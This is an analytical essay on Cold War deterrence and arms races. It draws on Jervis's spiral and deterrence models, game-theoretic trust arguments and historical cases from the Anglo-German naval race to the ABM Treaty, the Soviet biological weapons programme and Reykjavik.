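Tailored deterrence means choosing threats to suit what a particular rival values and fears. The Pentagon adopted the phrase in 2006, but the Carter administration had already tried the idea in a 1980 directive, PD-59. American intelligence had judged that Soviet leaders cared most about their personal power, the structures of the Soviet state and their hold on Eastern Europe. The United States targeted all three, though Politburo members were far down the list. Officials leaked the essence of the directive so that Moscow would know.

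This avoided the mistake of the southern ministers, who threatened cities that the generals did not much mind losing. But Soviet officials told Hines that they saw PD-59 as a plan to kill their leadership in a surprise attack. If they were typical, the directive made war look worse to Soviet leaders but also made peace look more dangerous, and we do not know which effect was greater. A threat to a regime's survival is especially likely to have both effects, because the weapons that could punish its leaders for an attack could also be used to overthrow them even if they had not attacked.

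The threatening government can reduce this danger by convincing the rival that it will be punished only if it attacks. In the border example, an assurance that raised the value of the status quo from −15 to −10 would deter the generals even if the threat stayed the same. The same assurance would not restrain a government that wanted the valley for its own sake and had never feared an invasion.

Sometimes learning how much damage a war would do to its own country is enough to deter a government. According to Danilevich, Fidel Castro pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to take a tougher line with Washington, including possible nuclear strikes. Moscow sent experts to explain what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, and he soon stopped asking. They did not have to change his opinion of the Americans or of socialism. He was also under far less pressure than during the Cuban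 Missile Crisis of October 1962.

Schlesinger and Marshall instead used their knowledge of Soviet fears to try to win a long competition. They reasoned that accurate American weapons and forces able to strike deep inside the Soviet Union would push Moscow to spend more on defences, leaving less for offensive weapons. The Strategy Bridge judges the policy a success, noting that air defence never fell below 15 per cent of Soviet military spending. The policy relied on frightened Soviet planners buying radars and interceptors, but they had also kept the option of firing first.

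## Do misread motives cause arms races?

Schlesinger and Marshall wanted the Soviet Union to respond to American weapons by buying defences. Critics of American weapons programmes feared that it would respond by buying missiles, which would frighten the United States into buying more. Such a race is a mistake if both governments want only safety, and either might slow it by recognising the other's fear. But if one government wants more than safety, the other may be right to arm.

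### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis described both possibilities in a 1976 book, and an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching note, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, condenses the book into two models. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival and expects it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or offended and behaves worse. The first government decides that its threat was too mild and makes a harsher one, and two states with only minor differences may end up at war. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession and expects it to satisfy the rival. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally refuses, the rival does not believe the refusal and goes too far.

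In the radar case, more southern missiles would alarm a frightened northern government but might deter one that wants the valley. Withdrawing them could reassure the first kind of government but embolden the second. The south needs some idea of what the north wants to choose sensibly.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives examples of both mistakes. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth", a version of the verse Kennedy applied to Soviet fears fourteen years later. Senator Tom Connally added that only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Both men assumed that Moscow knew the treaty was defensive, so they would have taken any Soviet objection as an admission of aggressive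 intent. British governments in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Their view of how the First World War had started inclined them to think Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they adopted a policy that would have suited a Germany content with the status quo.

The effect of conciliation also depends on how the rival sees itself, according to the MIT note. An aggressor that knows it is the aggressor will assume that others know it too, and will take a concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party. The note's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which it describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over. The note also warns against conceding anything that makes the rival stronger, since the rival may then want things it could not have taken before.

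### How much trust does restraint require?

A simple game shows how two security seekers can end up in an arms race. The south and the north each choose whether to arm, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how much the south values each outcome.

| | North restrains | North arms |
|---|---|---|
| South restrains | 4 | 0 |
| South arms | 3 | 2 |

The south prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, which makes it a security seeker. Jervis compares this preference to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather eat venison than rabbit, but a hunter who expects someone else to chase a rabbit will chase one too.

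Let *t* be the south's estimate of the chance that the north will restrain. The south can expect 4*t* + 0(1 − *t*) = 4*t* if it restrains and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + *t* if it arms. Restraint is at least as good when 4*t* ≥ 2 + *t*, so the south will restrain only if *t* is at least 2/3. If both governments want only safety but each puts the chance that the other will restrain at 60 per cent, both will arm, and each will get 2 when it could have had 4. Neither has necessarily misread the evidence, because 60 per cent may be a fair estimate given what each government knows about the other.

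An expansionist state would value arming alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. It could then expect 3*t* from restraint and 2 + 2*t* from arming, so it would arm whatever it thought of the other side. The south therefore has to consider both whether the north is a security seeker and whether a security-seeking north would trust the south. Suppose the south is 90 per cent sure that the north wants only safety, but sees only a 70 per cent chance that such a government would trust it enough to hold back. The chance of northern restraint is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, and the south arms. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses "mistrust" for doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what each side believes the other believes. In this example, a small amount of mistrust combined with a small amount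 of misunderstanding is enough to start an arms race.

The result depends heavily on the south's payoff of 0 if it restrains while the north arms. Suppose inspectors or satellites would reveal northern rearmament early enough for the south to catch up, which raises that payoff to 1.5. Restraint is then worth 4*t* + 1.5(1 − *t*), or 1.5 + 2.5*t*. This is at least the 2 + *t* from arming when *t* ≥ 1/3, so the south can restrain even if it thinks the north will probably arm. It can do so without thinking better of the north's motives, because being wrong about them would now do less harm.

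Jervis thought fear of being exploited in this way drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor showed its intentions, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to respond to every disturbance. He also suggested splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

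Governments sometimes reason this way, though not always completely. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if only Britain built a line there, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

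### Kydd's theory of trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of arms races on games like this one in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defined trust as a state's estimate of the chance that the other is a security seeker, and showed that suspicion can grow even when both states reason correctly. Suppose the south gives the north a 60 per cent chance of being a security seeker, and believes that a security seeker would arm half the time out of mistrust while an expansionist always would. If the north arms, the south should lower its estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 per cent. This correct inference is tragic if the north wanted only safety. But Kydd thought that in most spirals at least one side really was expansionist, so they were not tragic in this way. He saw the early Cold War as one of these, a contest between an initially trusting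 United States and a Soviet Union that was suspicious and potentially expansionist.

Kydd also argued that two security seekers can always reach mutual restraint, however little they trust each other, by starting with a smaller matter. Suppose each puts the chance that the other is a security seeker at 40 per cent. They first decide whether to keep aircraft away from one stretch of the border, which matters a fraction *a* as much as the main decision, and each will restrain in the main decision only if both restrained in the first. With the payoffs above, a security seeker can expect a total of 1.6*a* + 2.8 if it restrains in the small matter and 2.4*a* + 2 if it does not, so it restrains as long as *a* is no more than 1. An expansionist can expect 1.2*a* + 2.8 if it restrains in the small matter to appear harmless and 2.8*a* + 2 if it does not, so it reveals itself by not restraining if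 *a* is at least 1/2. If trust is only 20 per cent, the first step has to be smaller, with *a* between about 0.22 and 0.29.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had volunteers play a version of Kydd's game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, players with peaceful preferences recognised each other best when the stakes in the first round were moderate. But they co-operated much less often than his model implies, and low initial trust held them back even at those stakes.

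### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain and Germany competed in building battleships for more than a decade before the First World War. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". Britain therefore had much more to lose than Germany if it alone showed restraint. Jervis considers the British half right. The German navy was indeed a tool to use against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

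Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the Anglo-German naval race was not a spiral. She writes for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute critical of arms control. As early as 1900, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a German fleet so strong that Britain, even if it won a war, would be too weak afterwards to protect its position in the world. The British government needed money for social programmes and wanted an agreement to slow construction. By Dodge's account, Germany was mainly stalling in the talks of 1909 to 1911, until its fleet was strong enough to be safe from a preventive attack. The German foreign secretary, Wilhelm von Schoen, said that if the English wanted a naval agreement, they "must pay a price for it in the political sphere". Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have left France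 and Russia to face Germany alone.

This was a real conflict of aims, and better information about German motives would not have removed it. The German building schedule also supports Dodge. A law of 1908 provided for four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that, and the rate did fall in 1912, even though Britain had stepped up its own building. But Dodge goes too far in saying there was no action and reaction. Britain was plainly reacting to Germany, and Tirpitz had planned his fleet with the size of Britain's in mind. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Germany then had to build bigger ships and widen the Kiel Canal for them.

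Misperception made the Anglo-German naval race more expensive. In 1909 British officials feared that Germany was secretly building ships ahead of schedule, and Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts after a cabinet dispute over whether it needed four or six. Winston Churchill, who had argued for four, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. Some campaigners for disarmament blamed the scare on Herbert Mulliner, an arms manufacturer who had warned the government about German shipbuilding capacity. Dodge, relying on the naval historian Arthur Marder, disagrees, saying that Mulliner had no influence on the Admiralty's programme. Domestic interests may have mattered more in Germany, where some historians believe the fleet also helped hold together a political alliance of landowners and industrialists.

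### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. According to an intelligence estimate of August 1958, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

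The agencies' next major forecast, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was lower but still much too high. They drastically reduced it in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The table compares both forecasts with what the agencies believed by late 1963, as recorded in a further estimate. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published all three estimates.

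| Soviet ICBM launchers | 1959 estimate | Air Force dissent, 1959 | September 1961 estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September) | 4, besides the test range |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 105–120 (October) |

The analysts disagreed about Soviet motives. Most thought Moscow wanted enough missiles for a substantial deterrent and the option of striking first, while the Air Force's intelligence chief thought it wanted "decisive military superiority". But their missile figures for 1961 were nearly the same, and nearly equally wrong. They had all missed a decision that Soviet leaders probably made in about 1958 to deploy very few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. In September 1961 most of the agencies still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. Moscow later built far more, so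 the agencies may have judged its aim correctly but expected the missiles too early.

American analysts misjudged Soviet priorities. By September 1961 the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, later called it ethnocentric of Americans to have expected Moscow to aim first at America. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he calculated that by 1963 the forecasts had been too low on shorter-range missiles by about as much as they were too high on ICBMs. Khrushchev had also boasted of missiles he did not have, so the analysts had to contend with deception as well as their own assumptions.

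It is harder to say how much the mistake added to the arms race. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes the crisis to the effect that Soviet missile tests and space flights had on officials, legislators and the public. That judgement is self-serving, but Sputnik would have alarmed Americans whatever the estimates had been. The United States also went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the gap had vanished. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara told Kennedy that a number close to this was the lowest he could take to Congress without a political disaster.

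### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In a 1967 speech, McNamara drew a general lesson from the missile gap. He said that uncertainty about Soviet plans had led the United States to build more than it needed, that the Soviet Union had reacted, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race. Others went further and claimed that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. To test that claim, Wohlstetter went through the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress, including figures only recently made public, and found 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers made between 1962 and 1971.

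Nearly all the predictions were too low. Each gave a range, and the midpoint was higher than the actual number in only 2 cases out of 51. Even the top of the range was higher in only 9. On average, the midpoint was 67 per cent of the actual number for ICBMs and 74 per cent for submarine missiles. These totals include missiles that the Soviet Union had already deployed or begun to install when the prediction was made, which were easy to count. Excluding those missiles, Wohlstetter found that the ICBM force had grown about three times as much as the midpoints implied.

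He thought officials were overcorrecting after their embarrassment over the missile gap and projecting an American idea onto Moscow. Many American strategists believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, so they assumed that Soviet leaders would stop at about 200. If he was right, Americans made opposite errors by assuming that Moscow thought as they did. In the late 1950s they expected it to give priority to intercontinental missiles, and in the 1960s they expected it to be content with a few.

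Wohlstetter also denied that exaggerated fears must lead to a race. A 1958 study had argued that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy those. Wohlstetter replied that half a million missiles would have cost more than the entire American national product, and that any government would have given up long before building that many. A government that overestimates a threat may even decide that responding is pointless, which was McNamara's main argument against a large missile defence. American spending on strategic forces had been falling since about 1961.

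The 51 predictions refute the claim that Americans always overestimated, but they are not independent tests, since officials were misjudging the same Soviet build-up year after year. They also don't explain why the Soviet Union built so many missiles. It may have been reacting to the American build-up of the early 1960s, or to its humiliation over Cuba, in which case the Soviet side of the spiral worked much as McNamara said.

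### The dispute over action and reaction

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied to Wohlstetter in the 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), explains in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that the elder Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures. He thought neither side could gain anything from a numerical lead, and that the two governments were imitating each other. When Moscow began building missile defences in the 1960s, the United States put several warheads on each missile to get past them, and Moscow then started to do the same. Warnke proposed that Washington suspend many of its programmes and go further if Moscow froze its own build-up.

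Dodge rejects the idea that American weapons drive rivals to arm and that American restraint would stop them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) had earlier traced this idea to critics of the early 1960s. Dodge's main evidence is that rivals did not reciprocate American restraint. She quotes Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". After the Cold War the United States stopped nuclear testing and cut its nuclear weapons in Europe by 97 per cent from their peak. Russia kept almost all its types of shorter-range nuclear weapon, China began a large build-up and North Korea acquired the bomb. Dodge attributes the temporary slowdown in Russia's programme to a lack of money. She makes a similar case about the missile defence talks that led to the ABM Treaty.

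This is good evidence against Warnke's hope that rivals would copy American restraint, but weaker evidence that American arming has no effect on them. In the game above, a security seeker that puts the chance of continued American restraint at 50 per cent will arm, even if the United States is currently holding back. Rivals may also be reacting to another country. Dodge lists Pakistan among the countries that American restraint failed to influence, but Pakistan tested its bombs in May 1998, within three weeks of India's tests.

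Dodge herself thinks that rivals react to American decisions. She writes that Reagan got Moscow's attention by abandoning the SALT limits in 1986, and that this apparently made later treaties easier to negotiate. In her account of the naval race, British determination strengthened German support for better relations. She disagrees with Warnke about how rivals react. He expected American weapons to make Moscow build more, while she expects them to make it more willing to settle. Jervis's two models differ in much the same way. Colin Gray, a critic of arms control, took a middle position in *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray 1982). He thought the phrase "arms race" misled people as much as it informed them, but accepted that each superpower was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons.

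### Mistakes, conflicts of aim and domestic interests

If two governments wanted only safety and could read each other's secret files, they would have good reason to stop their arms race. This would be true even if neither had made a mistake, as with the two governments that were each 60 per cent confident. A lecture note from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treats tragic spirals between states competing for security as a separate kind.

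British officials would have continued the naval race even if they had read Germany's files, because they would have found Tirpitz's plans for a fleet that could threaten Britain. They might, however, have ordered fewer than eight new ships in 1909. In 1961 satellite photographs gave Washington information almost as good as the Soviet files, and belief in a missile gap disappeared within months, but the American build-up continued. By then it depended on fear, a wish to stay ahead, and what Congress and the Air Force would accept.

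The Soviet build-up that the officials Wohlstetter studied kept underestimating had several causes too. A convincing American assurance might have changed the minds of the Soviet officers who wanted a lead for safety. But the arms industry's managers would have wanted to keep their factories busy however peaceful they thought Washington was.

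## What happened when arms control negotiators assumed shared aims?

Governments can sign a treaty to slow an arms race without having the same motives. Two neighbouring governments might both agree to pull their radars back from the border, one because it cannot afford to run them and the other because they frighten it. Their interests overlap, at least while the first is short of money. American negotiators sometimes expected Moscow to see a treaty as they did and to behave afterwards as they thought they would. The results on missile defence disappointed them, and a ban on biological weapons failed badly, but a treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 eliminated almost 2,700 missiles.

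### McNamara's prediction

McNamara stated his assumption of shared aims in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, which he sent to President Johnson in December 1964. It attributed "the same general strategic objectives" to the United States and the Soviet Union. Under this assumption, each wanted to deter an attack by being able to retaliate after a first strike, and to limit damage to its own people and industry if war came anyway.

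In 1966 the Soviet Union was building a defence against ballistic missiles around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a similar system, called Nike-X. McNamara argued in the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966) that the Soviet Union had "essentially the same requirement" for assured destruction as the United States. He predicted that it would therefore respond to an effective American defence by building more missiles, leaving Americans no safer. It seemed to follow that if neither country defended its cities, neither would need a larger arsenal.

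Suppose a government wants 400 warheads to reach enemy cities. If the enemy's defences would stop half of them, it has to launch 800. Without those defences, 400 are enough. But suppose its generals also want to destroy 1,000 enemy missile silos and allow two warheads for each. They need another 2,000, even if the enemy has no defences. Giving up defences therefore limits the other side's arsenal only if that side wants its warheads mainly for destroying cities.

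McNamara had some evidence that Soviet leaders did not think as he did. He noted in his memorandum that they had spent substantially more than the United States on air defence for over a decade, although American commanders expected about 85 per cent of their bombers to get through. According to The Strategy Bridge, Moscow spent more on defences than on long-range offensive forces until the early 1960s. McNamara concluded from this record that the Soviet Union would probably put missile defences around its major cities. He doesn't seem to have asked whether a government that spent so heavily on defence would accept his argument against it.

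### Kosygin in London and Glassboro

In London in February 1967, the British prime minister and foreign secretary put a version of the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and urged him to help stop the development of missile defences. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record. Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". But he also said he fully understood that one side's defences prompted the other to develop new offensive weapons, and that he did not want to build them because they were very costly. He warned twice that if governments gave up missile defences, they would spend the money saved on offensive weapons.

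Kosygin understood the American reasoning and accepted part of it, but disputed the prediction. On 1 March the State Department sent the notes to the White House, calling them the best insight yet into how Soviet leaders saw the issue.

Johnson met Kosygin that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain his case over lunch. Dodge cites Kosygin's retort that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones immoral as evidence that Kosygin did not share American assumptions. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* also records a more practical objection. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain if governments built no missile defences but went on developing other weapons, and said he would agree with McNamara if they considered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that he had meant both. Two days later Kosygin still thought the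 Americans were offering to discuss only defensive systems, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also saw little hope of progress on disarmament while the Vietnam War went on.

Each government's position suited its forces. In a passage included in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021), the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls that the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defences, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive weapons. He found this understandable because the Soviet Union was making progress with defences and the United States had a huge lead in offensive weapons. Someone who shared all of McNamara's values might have answered much as Kosygin did if he had been premier of the weaker country.

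### The ABM Treaty and the warheads

Yuri Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in talks on strategic arms, writes that American reasons reached Soviet leaders "in the long run". The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site per country. An interim agreement signed on the same day as the treaty froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Together the two agreements are known as SALT I.

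Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted by the National Security Archive). But the *Special SALT Brief* (1972), briefing notes from Kissinger's office, makes a case for SALT I that does not depend on Soviet leaders thinking like Americans. It argues that the American defence system would be limited in any case, and that the agreements affected no American offensive programme then under way. It adds that Soviet factories were in full production and that the United States could not compete in numbers of missiles until 1978.

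Dodge presents the treaty as a case of mirror-imaging. She argues that Washington expected Soviet leaders to accept that both countries should stay vulnerable, and thought it could teach them the idea if they did not. J.D. Crouch, whom she quotes, called the American approach to the talks "a seminar". In her account, Moscow instead used the treaty to limit American defences and put the money it saved into missiles. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s.

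These figures are good evidence against Kissinger's prediction, but the American arsenal grew as well. According to official figures at the time, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972, more than twice the Soviet number. By 1985 it had about 12,000 and the Soviet Union about 10,000, according to *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026). The Soviet total quadrupled while the American total doubled, but the United States still added more than 6,000 warheads, compared with about 7,500 for the Soviet Union. These counts vary with how one treats weapons carried by bombers.

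Both countries did this largely by putting several warheads on each missile, which the 1972 agreements did not restrict. The United States started in 1970 and the Soviet Union in 1974. In 1966 McNamara had justified American multiple warheads partly as a precaution against a full-scale Soviet missile defence. The ABM Treaty ruled out such a defence, yet the United States kept installing them. Kissinger's prediction was therefore wrong about his own country too, which a failure to understand foreigners cannot explain. Planners in both countries had many targets besides cities and a new technology that the agreements allowed. Officials who expected the Soviet Union to stop at a modest deterrent were probably assuming a restraint that the United States also lacked.

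Soviet officials told Hines that the build-up came from a wish for safety and the demands of the arms industry. Any other reasons Moscow had are harder to establish. The new missiles led many Americans to fear that their own land-based missiles had become vulnerable. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts how this fear helped justify a new generation of American missiles and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence plan that Reagan announced in 1983.

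### Arms control as competition

James Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) names two American officials who did believe in mutual vulnerability, Gerard Smith, who led the delegation at SALT I, and William Rogers, the secretary of state. They wanted limits on missile defences and on multiple warheads. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to keep as much of the American lead in these technologies as possible, and Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability brought stability. Cameron builds on other historians' argument that in the 1970s Washington used the talks to limit the number of Soviet weapons while leaving American technology unrestricted.

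The United States gained something from this. In 1980 it estimated that 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos that accurate American warheads might destroy. Half of the American warheads were on submarines, which are much harder to find. Smith and Rogers may fit Dodge's description of naive Americans facing a calculating Soviet government, but Nixon and Laird hardly do.

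By the 1980s the two governments had swapped positions, with the Soviet Union seeking strict limits on missile defences and Reagan wanting to build them. Soviet officials argued that an American shield would encourage Washington to strike first, because the shield would then need to stop only the Soviet missiles that survived. McNamara had tried to explain a similar argument to Kosygin. Soviet leaders may have learned it from the Americans, but they also had a strong interest in making it, since the United States was now ahead in the relevant technology. Cameron argues that each government used the language of stability to protect its own forces and limit the other's.

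Dodge's other evidence is that Russia did not start an arms race when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. In May 2002, five months after Washington announced the withdrawal and shortly before it took effect, the two presidents agreed to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. According to Nazarkin, Moscow had reserved the right to leave START, the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, if Washington broke the ABM Treaty, but it did not leave. This counts against predictions of a prompt Russian build-up. But Russia was short of money and its old missiles were wearing out, so it is hard to know what a richer Russia would have done.

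### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, which made them less useful for guiding a nationwide defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space, until the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that it was a violation.

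The radar's purpose was probably less alarming than its location suggested. A 1986 CIA report, which Dodge cites, describes the radar in its title as closing "the final gap" in Soviet early warning of a missile attack. Soviet officials later said that radars in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed them, would have cost much more. If they were telling the truth, their government cheated to get early warning cheaply, not to build a forbidden missile defense. The Soviet government feared an attack and wanted to keep the treaty, but it still broke the treaty deliberately and lied about it for six years.

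The Americans could discover this without trusting Moscow because the treaty relied on each country's own satellites and other intelligence to verify compliance. These were good at finding silos and enormous radars but much less useful for monitoring laboratories.

### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

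Moscow had long resisted foreign inspection. Washington accepted a treaty without it partly because American officials thought the weapons had so little military value that a country keeping them in secret would gain almost nothing. Soviet officials disagreed, and their government expanded its programme after signing. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

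Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), attribute part of the expansion to scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. He promoted genetic engineering as a source of new weapons, which was also a way to get money for a science that had suffered badly under Stalin and Khrushchev. Like the missile factory managers, the scientists wanted to keep their work going whatever the United States did.

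In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

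Some Soviet participants said they had thought the United States was doing the same. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the American renunciation was a fraud. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them closed or converted to other work. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying the American programme continued.

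Alibek is a fairly good witness to what scientists in the programme believed, but a much weaker one to why the country's leaders approved it. The leaders would have had a reason to tell their scientists that the Americans were cheating whether or not they believed it themselves, so what the scientists heard is very weak evidence of what the leaders believed.

Washington may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat who had worked on SALT, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of one. If he was right, one part of the American government was undermining a promise that another part was keeping. But historians have not found Soviet papers showing that such reports influenced Moscow's decision to expand its own programme. The reports cannot explain why the Soviet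 programme existed, because it began in the 1920s.

Soviet accusations are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. In the 1980s the KGB spread a story it had invented, that American scientists had created the AIDS virus. Sincere suspicion might have led the Soviet government to demand inspections, but inspectors would have found its own laboratories too. Soviet leaders may well have engaged in mirror-imaging by assuming that Washington was hiding what they were hiding, but the evidence is suggestive at best.

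Both governments presumably wanted to avoid a plague at home, but this shared motive did not make the treaty work, because Moscow could hope to benefit from everyone else's disarmament while keeping its own weapons. Inspections would have made cheating riskier, though biological weapons would have been harder to inspect for than missiles because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within about two years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

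### Gorbachev's offer to abolish nuclear weapons

After the war scare of 1983, Reagan decided that he needed to talk to the Soviet leadership. He met Gorbachev at Geneva in November 1985, and they jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Under his plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would first halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and the other nuclear powers would join later.

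Documents published with the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) show that the administration disagreed over whether Gorbachev was sincere in proposing to abolish nuclear weapons. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda" and thought Gorbachev was trying to stop SDI by appealing to Reagan's own wish for a world without nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger agreed, but Secretary of State George Shultz saw an opportunity.

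The sceptics were right about Marshal Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko, who wrote the plan. The two men thought Washington would almost certainly refuse it, and they expected to gain good publicity and a stronger negotiating position. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would still have its advantage in conventional forces. But Gorbachev, according to his spokesman Andrey Grachev, thought Reagan might agree because he too wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. By adopting the plan, Gorbachev also committed his own generals to deep cuts. An American analyst who correctly identified Akhromeyev and Kornienko's motives would have misjudged Gorbachev's.

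Reagan could respond to Gorbachev's plan without first deciding whether it was sincere. He wrote in his diary that Washington should say it shared the goals and wanted to work out the details, and that "if it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them." Gorbachev suggested the same test in April, when he asked visiting American congressmen why nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word". He wrongly believed that Washington had dismissed his plan as propaganda, an understandable mistake because Reagan's official reply had taken up only part of the first stage.

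### Reykjavik

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. They failed because Gorbachev wanted research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, confined to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan knew that the Soviets feared the shield, and repeatedly offered to share it. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. Reagan was sincere, by most accounts, but he was asking a rival to rely for its safety on a promise that a later president could break. He seems to have assumed that Gorbachev knew his intentions as well as he did.

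The Americans proposed to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years while allowing both sides to keep bombers. Both leaders wanted fewer nuclear weapons, but this plan would have favoured the United States, which had air bases near the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had none near the United States and relied on its land-based missiles.

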